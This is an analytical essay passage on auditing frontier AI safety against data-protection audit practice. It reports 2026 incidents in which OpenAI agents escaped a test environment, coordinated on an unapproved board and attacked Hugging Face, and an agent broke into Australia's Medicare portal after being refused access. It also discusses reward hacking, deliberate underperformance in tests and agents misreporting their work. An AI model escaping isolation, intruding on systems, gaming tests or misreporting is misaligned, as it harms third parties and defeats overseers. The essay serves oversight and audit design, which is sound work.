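Some caution about the outside model is also warranted, because *Frontier AI Auditing* has several co-authors who work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These organisations assess AI models and would probably get more work if developers followed the paper's advice. The paper discloses the affiliations, but its cost estimates would be more credible if someone without that interest checked them.

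### What safety auditors lack

When the ICO's auditors find personal data that a company should have deleted, they can name the article of the law the company breached. For frontier AI, however, Brundage and colleagues state that no generally accepted, sufficiently detailed audit criteria exist. Vadlamani and colleagues say the same about safety, unlike fairness, for which they note that regulators at least have the four-fifths rule.

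Even a numerical standard does not settle every dispute. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the argument over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that a given score meant the same risk in both groups. The two sides measured fairness differently, so the same program could pass one test and fail the other. A safety standard would have to specify which failures count, how to measure them and how many are too many.

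For now, auditors mostly have developers' promises to check. They can check a promise not to release a model that gives "serious help" with biological weapons only once someone defines "serious help." But the developer usually writes that definition and can change it.

Outside safety auditors also need an invitation from the developer, whereas the ICO can force an audit if necessary. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assume the worst when a company withholds evidence without a good reason, much as the Dutch Court did when agencies could not document their IT controls. However, a poor rating has little effect if no regulator, customer or insurer acts on it.

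Developers have reasons to limit access. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without any of its safeguards. Gomez and colleagues describe practical compromises, such as a closed computer environment from which auditors cannot copy anything. Apollo Research, for example, had limited time and a limited number of queries when it examined the internal reasoning of two OpenAI models.

The third problem is that auditors depend financially on the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop their frauds, as warnings about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Other professions treat getting 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees from one client as a threat to its independence. A specialised auditor with five equally large clients would exceed those limits, because it would get 20 per cent from each. Brundage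 and colleagues want progress by the end of 2026 on ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the companies they audit.

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it for the access its work requires. METR (2026) disclosed that it had evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigated at OpenAI after OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Both groups stood by their findings, but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report.

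### Audit laws and the White House accord

Existing rules cover part of what a safety auditor would need. In a comparison by Brundage and colleagues, two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, fully cover information security but only partly cover deliberate misuse and unintended behaviour of a model, while the EU's code of practice fully covers all three.

A proposed federal law, the Frontier Act, would require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it and undergo an annual independent compliance audit, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* (July 2026). They would also have to publish quarterly assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The largest developers would face a further system of independent auditing.

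Such a law would give auditors the right to check whether a company keeps its promises. However, if the company writes the framework, the audit could confirm full compliance with a weak one. Data protection law avoids this problem because a company cannot choose the rules its auditor applies.

In late September 2026, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes independent evaluation as one of its four safety measures. According to Reuters, the accord is one page long and does not specify how to carry out these evaluations. It also does not specify who chooses the evaluators, what they may see, or what happens after a bad result.

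### Embedded evaluators

That same month, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company for weeks or months. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of "employee-like access". Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but was still working out the details of access and reporting.

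According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood had already tried such an arrangement at OpenAI in July and August. They had deep access to code, documents and some staff, but they could publish only a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. They did not verify the company's fixes.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. It linked them to its commitments under the accord, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collected the terms:

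| Evaluator | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour after the main training | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal models |
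| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, two of the safeguards that Brundage and colleagues recommend. But evaluators have much less access than employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no evaluator can read the company's internal chat and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI answered that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and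 that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Mother Jones objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the evaluators' teams. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the objection is sound. An organisation that can reject auditors has some influence over the findings, even if it never rejects one.

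For an auditor, the larger gap, which thezvi identifies, is that none of the four projects mainly checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety procedures and commitments. The evaluators will study models, tests and monitoring, which could reveal failures that no document contains. But nobody is assigned to compare the minutes with the launches, which would need far less technical access than the work OpenAI has agreed to.

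### Who may publish

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. The companies feared that reports could reveal trade secrets and that evaluators could take what they had learned to a rival.

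Both companies disputed this account, at least in part. Anthropic said that its previous evaluators control their methods, conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it does not seek to approve whole reports and redacts only confidential information. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter that calls for evaluators to control their own findings.

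Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI allows OpenAI to ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly an essential part of the pilot.

Information from conversations is harder to publish. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for two days. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it and Apollo has no access to the logs, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions, but not that the system was switched off.

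The ICO's published summaries also leave out most of what its auditors found, but ICO staff have seen the full findings and can return to the company or take enforcement action. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the unredacted report to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator. An audit law could require that a regulator receive it, so that someone with the power to act would know about the two days.

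## Two incidents with OpenAI agents checked against a data-protection audit

In June and July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into other organisations' computer systems. OpenAI was testing its models both times and had not asked for either break-in. Because the outcomes are known, an auditor can use these two incidents to test which checks in the ICO's toolkit would have given a warning.

### The Medicare portal

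Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency responsible for it, has a web portal where researchers look up medical statistics. An OpenAI agent broke into the portal in the early hours of 19 June. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave the date as 18 June, which was still the date in California.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the event from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI had told it to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then obtained both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal.

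The harm was small. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor. He also said that the agent's contacts with three other government sites, including the Institute's, appeared "entirely normal". The emails and messages tabled two months later contradict this, because they show that the agent tried to get non-public data, which is not normal use of a public website.

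Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia noticed the break-in when it happened:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI sends an email to a public inbox at Services Australia |
| 11 September | Services Australia reads the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
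| 15 September | Services Australia confirms that the portal has a weakness |
| By 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |

OpenAI therefore took 54 days to find the break-in and another 29 to report it. The company said it spent the 29 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that OpenAI later conceded it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The delay mattered even though the agent had done little damage, because anyone else could have used the same weakness in the meantime.

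### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was evaluating several models' cybersecurity skills in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models got out of this environment and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. The model mainly responsible was a highly capable research model that OpenAI had not released and was running with reduced safeguards.

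METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

Accounts of the agents' apparent motive have changed. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would help them pass a test. METR later concluded that they had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers. On both accounts, the agents were pursuing a good test result rather than damage for its own sake.

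METR and Redwood Research examined only the events of 7 to 13 July because OpenAI asked them to look at that period, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). But the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the attack, according to OpenAI findings reported by CyberScoop (2026). OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An outside review covering events from May onward might have explained why nobody stopped the tests.

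OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Alignment here means that models behave as their developers intend. The plan in OpenAI's technical report includes stricter limits on network access, monitoring of the models' written reasoning, changes to training, and a central process for responding to incidents.

The report also states that the guardrails OpenAI uses on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. If so, the company already had a working control and had not applied it to its own research. This is OpenAI's claim about its own product, so an auditor would want to run the attack logs through the guardrails and see when they flag it.

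### Eight checks from the ICO's toolkit

Nobody carried out such an audit, so the table below is a reconstruction. It assumes that an auditor visited OpenAI in the spring of 2026 and applied eight checks from the ICO's working paper to agents under test. The last two columns give a judgement on whether the evidence would have revealed the failure beforehand.

| Subject | What the auditor checks | Evidence | Medicare | Hugging Face |
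|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned roles | Staff have defined responsibilities for running and securing the system | Job descriptions, organisation charts | No | No |
| Data-flow map | The organisation has mapped how data move along the supply chain | Supply-chain map, network diagrams | No, because the agent chose its own websites | In part, if a diagram showed what the test computers shared |
| Change management | The organisation controls new versions and consults buyers about them | Release process, change logs | No, because the model was internal | No, for the same reason |
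| Security testing | The organisation regularly tests its defences and repairs weaknesses | Reports of simulated attacks, repair policy | No at OpenAI; perhaps at Services Australia | In part, if the tests covered the research systems |
| Separate development environment | The AI system under development is separate from the main network | Separation plans in the design documents, proof that the separation happened | No, because the agent's task required internet access | Yes, if the auditor had the separation tested |
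| Network monitoring | Staff look for suspicious traffic and act on it | Monitoring procedure, log of issues | In part, if nobody was monitoring the agents' requests | Yes, if the log contained the warning signs |
| Breach reporting | The organisation records and escalates data breaches | Breach policy, breach log | No | In part, if the log included near misses |
| Human review | Reviewers have the skill, time and authority to overrule the system | Review procedure, results of tests with misleading data | No | No |

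The toolkit would have been more useful for Hugging Face than for Medicare. Its best check is on the separate development environment, because the ICO wants evidence that the separation "has been adhered to / happened" and not just a policy. The stated risk is that AI development could endanger the main network, so here the auditor treats AI as a danger to other systems. However, OpenAI's design documents would probably have described an isolated environment, and an auditor who read only those documents would have been satisfied.

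An auditor could also have found the warning signs when checking network monitoring. The ICO expects organisations to monitor both incoming and outgoing traffic and to investigate every issue they detect, so a log showing several escapes that nobody had investigated would have been an obvious finding. However, Axios reports that OpenAI missed some of the signs, so staff could not have logged those.

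The ICO's breach-reporting indicators cover personal data breaches, most of which British law requires organisations to report to the regulator within 72 hours. The files on the Medicare portal contained statistics, so OpenAI could have had a flawless procedure for personal data and still taken 29 days to send its email. OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that reporting a break-in by their agents was at their own discretion, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

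An auditor could apply the check more broadly and ask how quickly OpenAI tells other organisations about any break-in. Before June, the auditor might have found that no deadline existed, but still wouldn't have found that an agent was likely to break in.

### Why the agents went beyond their tasks

None of the eight checks requires the auditor to find out why an agent would carry on after a website had refused it access, although four passages in the ICO's working paper come close to requiring this.

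Under lawful basis, the auditor checks for "purpose drift". The ICO uses this term for an organisation that collects personal data for one purpose and then uses them for another, such as training a model. An agent that starts with research and ends with a break-in has also drifted from its purpose, but not in the ICO's sense. The organisation can fix its problem by finding a new legal ground or stopping the new use, but neither affects what an agent does on the internet.

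The data protection impact assessment (DPIA) has to summarise the system's purpose and the outputs the organisation expects. For the Medicare agent, the entry might have read "finds statistics on medical spending and answers questions about them". This would have been accurate, but nothing in the row would have prompted the writer to state what the agent must not do to get the statistics.

To meet the audit's human review requirements, the organisation needs a fallback in case reviewers doubt the system's competence. The Medicare agent was competent enough to break into a government portal, so reviewers who saw only its answers would have had no reason to use the fallback.

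The section on trade-offs covers the move from human work to automation. The ICO wants the organisation to test each further step for accuracy and have someone sign it off. Suppose an agent correctly reports that the government spent 41.2 million dollars on a certain treatment because it took the figure from a non-public file. It would pass the accuracy test, and an agent that stopped when it was refused access and left the answer blank would do worse.

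All four passages concern the data that go into a system, the answers that come out, or the people in charge, but both incidents happened in the steps the agents took to reach an answer. Those steps hardly matter for most of the systems the ICO had in mind in 2022, because software that scores CVs, for example, does not visit other people's websites to do it.

In the Hugging Face incident, an auditor largely didn't need to know why the agents misbehaved, because proper isolation would have stopped them whether they wanted the answers or the scoring rules. The reason matters more in the Medicare incident, because the agent needed the internet for its task. A barrier would have had to let it read public pages but stop it from breaking in, and nobody can design such a barrier without first identifying the break-in as a possible failure.

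### FMEA rows for the two incidents

A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) with the following rows would have listed the failures. The causes are hypotheses, because there is not enough public evidence to determine them.

| Step | Failure mode | Possible cause | Effect | Candidate controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent researches a question online | It carries on after a website refuses access, and breaks in | The test rewards only complete answers | Intrusion into another organisation's system | Full marks for reporting that data are not public; a gate outside the agent that blocks everything except ordinary reading |
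| An agent takes a cybersecurity test | It leaves the test environment to get a better result | Reduced safeguards and weak isolation | Attack on an outside organisation | The guardrails from the public products; automatic shutdown at the first contact with an outside system |
| Many agents take the test at the same time | They exchange messages and act together | They share infrastructure | One agent's discovery spreads to hundreds | Separate storage for each agent; an alarm for any exchange between them |
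| Staff notice that an agent has escaped | They fix the immediate problem and continue testing | Nobody is responsible for finding the cause | Another agent escapes | A central log with a named owner; no further tests until someone has explained the escape |
| The company discovers a past break-in | It finishes its investigation before it tells the victim | There is no deadline | Others can use the same weakness | A short first notice within 72 hours, sent to a person who confirms receipt |

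The cause in the first row takes little effort to control. Suppose a test contains 100 questions, and the answers to five of them are not public. An agent that respects every refusal can answer 95, while one that breaks in can answer all 100. If the developer trains the model on this score, the training rewards break-ins. This would be a case of reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way that its developers did not intend. If the test instead gives full marks for answering "these data are not public" to those five questions, breaking in does not raise the agent's score.

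Even if the audit includes the row, its risk priority number could put it near the bottom of the list. OpenAI found the Medicare incident in a review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. On the radiotherapy scale, the lowest occurrence score, 1, stands for 0.01 per cent of cases, which would be 100,000 break-ins in one billion runs. Any realistic rate would therefore score 1.

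If the team gave the Medicare incident a severity score of 3 for its minor effects, an occurrence score of 1, and a detection score of 10 because nobody noticed it, the total would be 3 × 1 × 10 = 30. A team working down its list from the highest score might never reach it. Yet the same failure in a hospital's medication system could kill patients, which would justify a severity of 10. Because an agent with internet access chooses where it goes, the team should score severity by the worst system the agent could plausibly enter. It should also score occurrence by break-ins per year instead of per run.

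### Could an auditor have written these rows before 2026?

An auditor could have written the first two rows in general terms. In 2025, Mylius had already applied system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to an agent that does research inside an AI company and might smuggle out its code. An auditor who considers that possible can also imagine an agent leaving its test environment.

The row about a refused request requires even less knowledge of AI. One of STPA's four kinds of unsafe control action is an action that lasts too long. Applying this to "the agent looks for data" gives "the agent goes on looking after a website has refused access". An auditor who worked through the method would have found this failure without having heard of a similar incident.

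The third row would have been harder to anticipate. An auditor could have asked whether agents that run at the same time can reach one another, but would hardly have predicted that about 700 of them would join an attack. The fourth row, about how staff respond to an escape, is ordinary safety management, like the investigations of near misses that hospitals and airlines have long carried out. The last row requires no knowledge of agents, because companies already have deadlines for reporting breaches of personal data.

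By late May 2026, the behaviour had already appeared in OpenAI's research environment, so an auditor there with access to the test records could have foreseen it. But an audit limited to personal data gives an auditor no reason to ask for those records.

This analysis benefits from hindsight. A worksheet from 2025 would also have listed dozens of failures that never happened, and a team with little time might well have started with those. The best evidence would be dated worksheets that AI developers wrote before 2026. If one lists the break-in but no control for it, the developer identified the danger and failed to act on it. If none lists the break-in, the problem was that the developers' search for failures missed it.

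### Findings of the Australian authorities

An official audit had found relevant weaknesses before the break-in. Information Age's *Govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident* reports that the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) examined how Services Australia and another agency handled cybersecurity incidents and rated the arrangements at both "partly effective". Services Australia agreed to ten recommendations. The audit concerned the response to attacks in general, so it would not have predicted that an AI agent would be involved. But it covered all serious incidents, whether or not they involved personal data, and in that respect it fits the Medicare case better than the ICO's check on breach reporting.

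After the break-in, the government ordered a rapid review. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese said in September the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the agent. On 10 November, he accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. The government did not release the findings or the report, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot check how thoroughly the review examined the failure to detect the agent.

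The review was not independent either. The prime minister's department ran it with several other bodies, including Services Australia, which therefore helped review its own failure to notice the break-in and its slow response to OpenAI's email.

The third recommendation, the most relevant for auditors, is that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reports of AI safety incidents, including "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". Unlike a rule about personal data, such a rule would apply to an agent that breaks into a portal full of harmless statistics. But the published review creates no duty to report and sets no start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026).

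Albanese went further than the recommendation by announcing that reporting would become mandatory. According to The Standard, his government plans to introduce a bill in 2027 and set up a regulator that can independently evaluate AI models and impose significant penalties. The government is also considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to prevent serious misconduct by their AI systems. Nobody has been prosecuted over the Medicare incident. According to a summary on the news aggregator HeadTopics, *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the federal police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not begun investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime.

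A reporting deadline would have solved only part of the problem. If OpenAI had had to report within 72 hours of recording the incident on 12 August, its notice would have reached Services Australia by 15 August, 26 days before the email did. The deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before the incident was recorded, when nobody at OpenAI knew about the break-in. To shorten that period, the law would also have to require developers to monitor running agents.

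## Safety failures that data-protection categories miss

A privacy auditor following the Medicare agent through the portal would have found little to report, because the agent saw only statistics and file names. Other dangerous failures involve no personal data, or involve it only by chance. Data protection still covers more safety failures than you might expect from its name.

### Physical harm in data protection law

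The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lists "physical, material or non-material damage" among the risks of processing personal data in Recital 75, part of the explanatory text before the binding articles. Suppose a hospital's software copies one patient's blood group into another patient's record, and the second patient dies after a transfusion. The software has produced inaccurate personal data, so this is both a data protection failure and a safety failure.

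Barberá (2025) wrote *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations*, an assessment of the risks of language models, for the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of Europe's privacy regulators. The top level of her severity scale includes loss of life, irreversible injury and harm to the biosphere. Her method also avoids a weakness of the ICO's ratings, which average good and bad scores. Most of her severity criteria are "stoppers", meaning that if any one of them scores 4, the overall severity is 4 regardless of the other scores.

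Data-protection guidance also recommends measures that a safety engineer would want. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025) recommends testing systems on rare cases and deliberately misleading inputs, watching for changes in the data, and having people check the outputs. It also warns of doctors who read a score of 0.8 as a definite diagnosis.

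In medicine, data protection and safety overlap almost completely. An X-ray filed under a patient's name is personal health data, so the accuracy of a fracture detector is a matter for the privacy regulator. A fairness check that compares error rates between groups of patients could reveal hidden stratification. An auditor who interpreted accuracy, fairness, security and human review broadly could have caught most of the problems with the hip-fracture detector.

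### Where the duty begins

The EDPS describes each risk in terms of a source, an event, a consequence and a control. The source is always the processing of personal data, and the event is always a breach of a provision of data protection law. The consequence may be physical harm, but an auditor considers it only if the source and the event are present. A program that doses chlorine for a town's water supply could make 500 people ill without processing any personal data, and an auditor using this scheme would then not consider the harm.

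The EDPS acknowledges that compliance is only a "proxy" for protecting people's rights. It also reminds institutions that its guidance does not replace their own risk assessments.

In data protection law, "accuracy" means that personal data are correct and up to date, while in machine learning it means the share of answers a system gets right, which the EDPS calls statistical accuracy. Poor statistical accuracy breaches the legal accuracy principle only if the system produces wrong personal data.

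If an AI assistant tells a nurse that a patient weighs 80 kg when he weighs 50 kg, the error is inaccurate personal data. If the assistant gives the right weight but overstates a drug's maximum dose per kilogram, the error is about the drug, so it isn't personal data. The resulting dose becomes inaccurate personal data once the nurse enters it in the patient's file, but by then the patient may already have received that dose.

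The GDPR's right to human review has a similar limit. People can ask for a review when a fully automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. This doesn't cover an agent's decision to delete a company's database, because that is not a decision about a person.

The EDPS guidance ends with a checklist of risks for each stage of the lifecycle. It lists "None" for deployment and retirement. For an institution that buys a system, it lists "None" for five of eleven stages, including the award of the contract. But doctors can start to rely too much on a classifier when it is deployed, and when it is retired, a booking system can leave patients waiting for a score that no longer arrives. The EDPS stresses that its list is incomplete, so "None" does not mean the stage is safe, but staff who work through the checklist get no prompt to look for these failures.

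The EDPS wrote the guidance as a privacy regulator and explicitly not in its other role as a supervisor under the EU's AI Act, which treats AI more like a product that has to be safe. It would therefore be unfair to blame the EDPS for all of these gaps. The danger is that an organisation presents a complete data protection impact assessment (DPIA) as proof that its system is safe.

### Malfunctions without personal data

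The simplest failure is a wrong output about something other than a person. A language model produces text that is likely to follow its input, but likely text can be false. In 2025, a report that Deloitte Australia had prepared for the government turned out to contain apparent AI errors, including references to works that do not exist and an invented quotation from a court. Pan and colleagues cite the case as a failure to verify sources.

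The nearest data-protection category, accuracy, would cover only part of this failure. If the invented quotation named a judge, the judge could object that it was inaccurate personal data. A minister who relied on the report to change a welfare rule could not make that objection, although the change could affect far more people.

A safety auditor would look up a sample of the references and trace the conclusions that depended on any false ones. This check works equally well for a quotation from a judge and a figure on the strength of a bridge.

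### Harm to bystanders

Some AI systems endanger people who never chose to use them. In late 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, when children could have been crossing the road. By early December the school district had counted 19 cases since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. Waymo then recalled the software. It reported no injuries.

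Data protection law may well apply to Waymo's cars, because their cameras film people who could be identified. The closest applicable check would then be a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which would cover how long Waymo keeps the footage and who can view it. Under a broad reading of recital 75 of the GDPR, the DPIA should also cover whether a car might hit someone it has filmed.

A broad reading of data-protection law has odd results. A car with cameras would need an assessment of the danger to children, while a car with only radar might not, even if it was more likely to hit them. A driver crouching on the hard shoulder might also fall outside the law if a truck's images were too blurred to identify anyone. A safety audit avoids these distinctions because it starts from the collision.

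### Dangerous help to a malicious user

A model can also cause harm by doing exactly what its user wants. Attackers can split a harmful job into harmless-looking steps and give a false reason for each. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding tool this way to attack about 30 organisations. The attackers posed as employees of a security firm testing defences. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that the group succeeded in a small number of cases.

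Security is the nearest data protection category, but it mainly covers protecting a system and its data from intruders. The EDPS recommends measures such as encryption, stricter log-ins and throttling, which limits how many requests a customer can send in a given time. Throttling could slow a large attack, but the other measures would hardly have helped because these attackers were customers with working accounts.

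If the attackers stole personal data, the organisations they broke into might have to report a breach after the attack. To stop such an attack in progress, the developer needs a control that assesses a customer's requests together, because each may seem harmless on its own. An auditor could test this control by splitting a simulated attack into 50 ordinary requests and recording how many get through before the developer intervenes.

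### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is possible because developers rarely have a direct measure of what they want, so they train a model on a proxy that is easier to calculate. If they want a program that is correct and fast, they may reward one that passes certain tests within a certain time. Training strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score, including tampering with the clock if that raises it.

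*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) documents this behaviour in OpenAI's o3. In one task, o3 was supposed to make a program faster. Instead, it searched the computer's memory for the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated, returned that answer, and interfered with the timing.

The rate depended heavily on the kind of task:

| Set of tasks | Runs | Runs with reward hacking | Share |
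|---|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks | 128 | 39 | 30.4% |
| General software tasks | 1,087 | 8 | 0.7% |

METR suggested that the models cheated more on the research tasks because they could see how the scoring worked. The figures are for a model from 2025 and are not estimates for current ones. But they show that an auditor cannot assume that a rate measured on one set of tests applies to another.

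The nearest data protection category is statistical accuracy. The ICO's auditors check whether an organisation has a test plan with tolerances for errors, but a model that games its tests would pass with high scores. The EDPS comes closer to the problem when it warns that an objective function (the formula that training tries to optimise) based only on overall accuracy may neglect minorities. Such a function is a bad proxy for the intended goal, but the EDPS treats it only as a source of bias.

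To detect reward hacking, an auditor has to look at how the system got its result. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer as a failure if it rests on unsound reasoning, and they count it as a success when a model that lacks evidence stops and asks for help. A developer that scored its tests this way would also remove some of the incentive to cheat.

### Deception

Deception here means that a model advances some goal by giving people a false picture of what it has done or can do. An agent might report that it ran all 40 safety checks when it ran only 12, because reporting all 40 earns a better score. A model can meet this definition whether or not it "knows" anything in the human sense.

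In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) from Apollo Research and OpenAI measured covert actions, a related behaviour in which a model breaks a rule or withholds effort and hides it. In one kind of test, the model reads that its developers will not release a model that does too well in chemistry, and then takes a chemistry exam. Some models gave wrong answers on purpose.

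In tests that deliberately tempted the model, o3 took covert actions in 13 per cent of cases, so this figure is not an estimate for ordinary use. After training meant to prevent covert actions, the rate in these tests fell to 0.4 per cent.

Transparency in data protection concerns what an organisation tells people about its use of their data, so a transparency check can miss deception by an agent. A company can publish a flawless privacy notice for an agent that misreports its own work. The accuracy principle would apply if the agent made a false statement about a person.

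As a privacy measure, Barberá recommends that developers keep logs that an auditor can read, and have models write out their reasoning. This could also help reveal safety failures. If the log contains "I only ran 12 checks but will report 40", the auditor has evidence that the agent planned to misreport its work. However, Pan and colleagues warn that the written reasoning may not match the process that produced the answer, so the auditor should also count the checks in the system's records, which the agent must not be able to edit.

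### Failures among many agents

When several agents work together, each can follow its own rules while the group does something nobody wanted. This can happen when agents lose instructions as they hand over work. If the first agent is told "do not contact customers" and each agent fails to pass this on in 5 per cent of cases, the chance that the instruction survives eight handovers is 0.95⁸, or about 66 per cent. The last agent would not receive it in about a third of tasks.

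Pan and colleagues cite 2026 experiments with a similar pattern. In some centrally managed groups, agents violated permissions more often as tasks passed through more levels of delegation, even where they completed more of their tasks. An auditor who measured only completed tasks would have concluded that the longer chains were better. The attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents exchanged messages, shows that the problem also occurs outside experiments.

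Privacy regulators have noticed part of the problem. According to Mondaq's *The UK’s ICO Publishes Its First Report On Agentic AI*, the ICO warns of "cascading hallucinations", in which agents spread false personal data from system to system. A data-flow map would show where this data could travel, and a clear division between controllers and processors would show who has to correct it.

A map of personal data does not show how AI agents influence one another, and two agents that exchange only passwords and code might not appear on it at all. A safety auditor would list every channel through which the agents can communicate, including shared storage, and then test the whole group together, because testing agents individually cannot reveal that a rule gets lost after several handovers.

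### Gradual psychological harm

A chatbot can harm a user over hundreds of conversations, none of which looks alarming by itself. If the developer rewards answers that users like, the model may learn to agree with them, even when a user believes his neighbours are spying on him. A user who finds the chatbot a patient and flattering companion may also spend less time with other people.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of chatbot and conversation, but not the amount of use. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so this result does not establish that heavy use causes loneliness.

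Data protection law applies more clearly to failures in conversations about a person's mental state than to most of the others, because these conversations are health data and Recital 75 of the GDPR lists non-material damage as a risk. The law can stop a company from using signs of depression to choose advertisements, but it doesn't specify how a chatbot should answer someone whose delusion is getting worse.

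Barberá discusses overreliance and manipulation, but leaves them out of her table of eleven privacy risks, each of which she ties to articles of the GDPR. She suggests human oversight of critical decisions, better digital literacy and labels on AI recommendations. A user who talks to a chatbot every night already knows that it is a machine, so a label would add little.

An auditor who samples single answers will probably miss a chatbot that keeps agreeing with a user as the user's beliefs become gradually stranger. The auditor would learn more by simulating one such user over 200 conversations and checking when the chatbot stops agreeing. For real users, the developer would need to compare the same people over time, with their consent.

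### Models that recognise a test

Many tests differ from real use in ways a model can detect. For example, the company in the instructions may be obviously fictional, the files may be unusually tidy, or a password may appear next to a note forbidding its use. A model's training data may also have included published tests. A model that recognises a test may behave more carefully than it would in real use.

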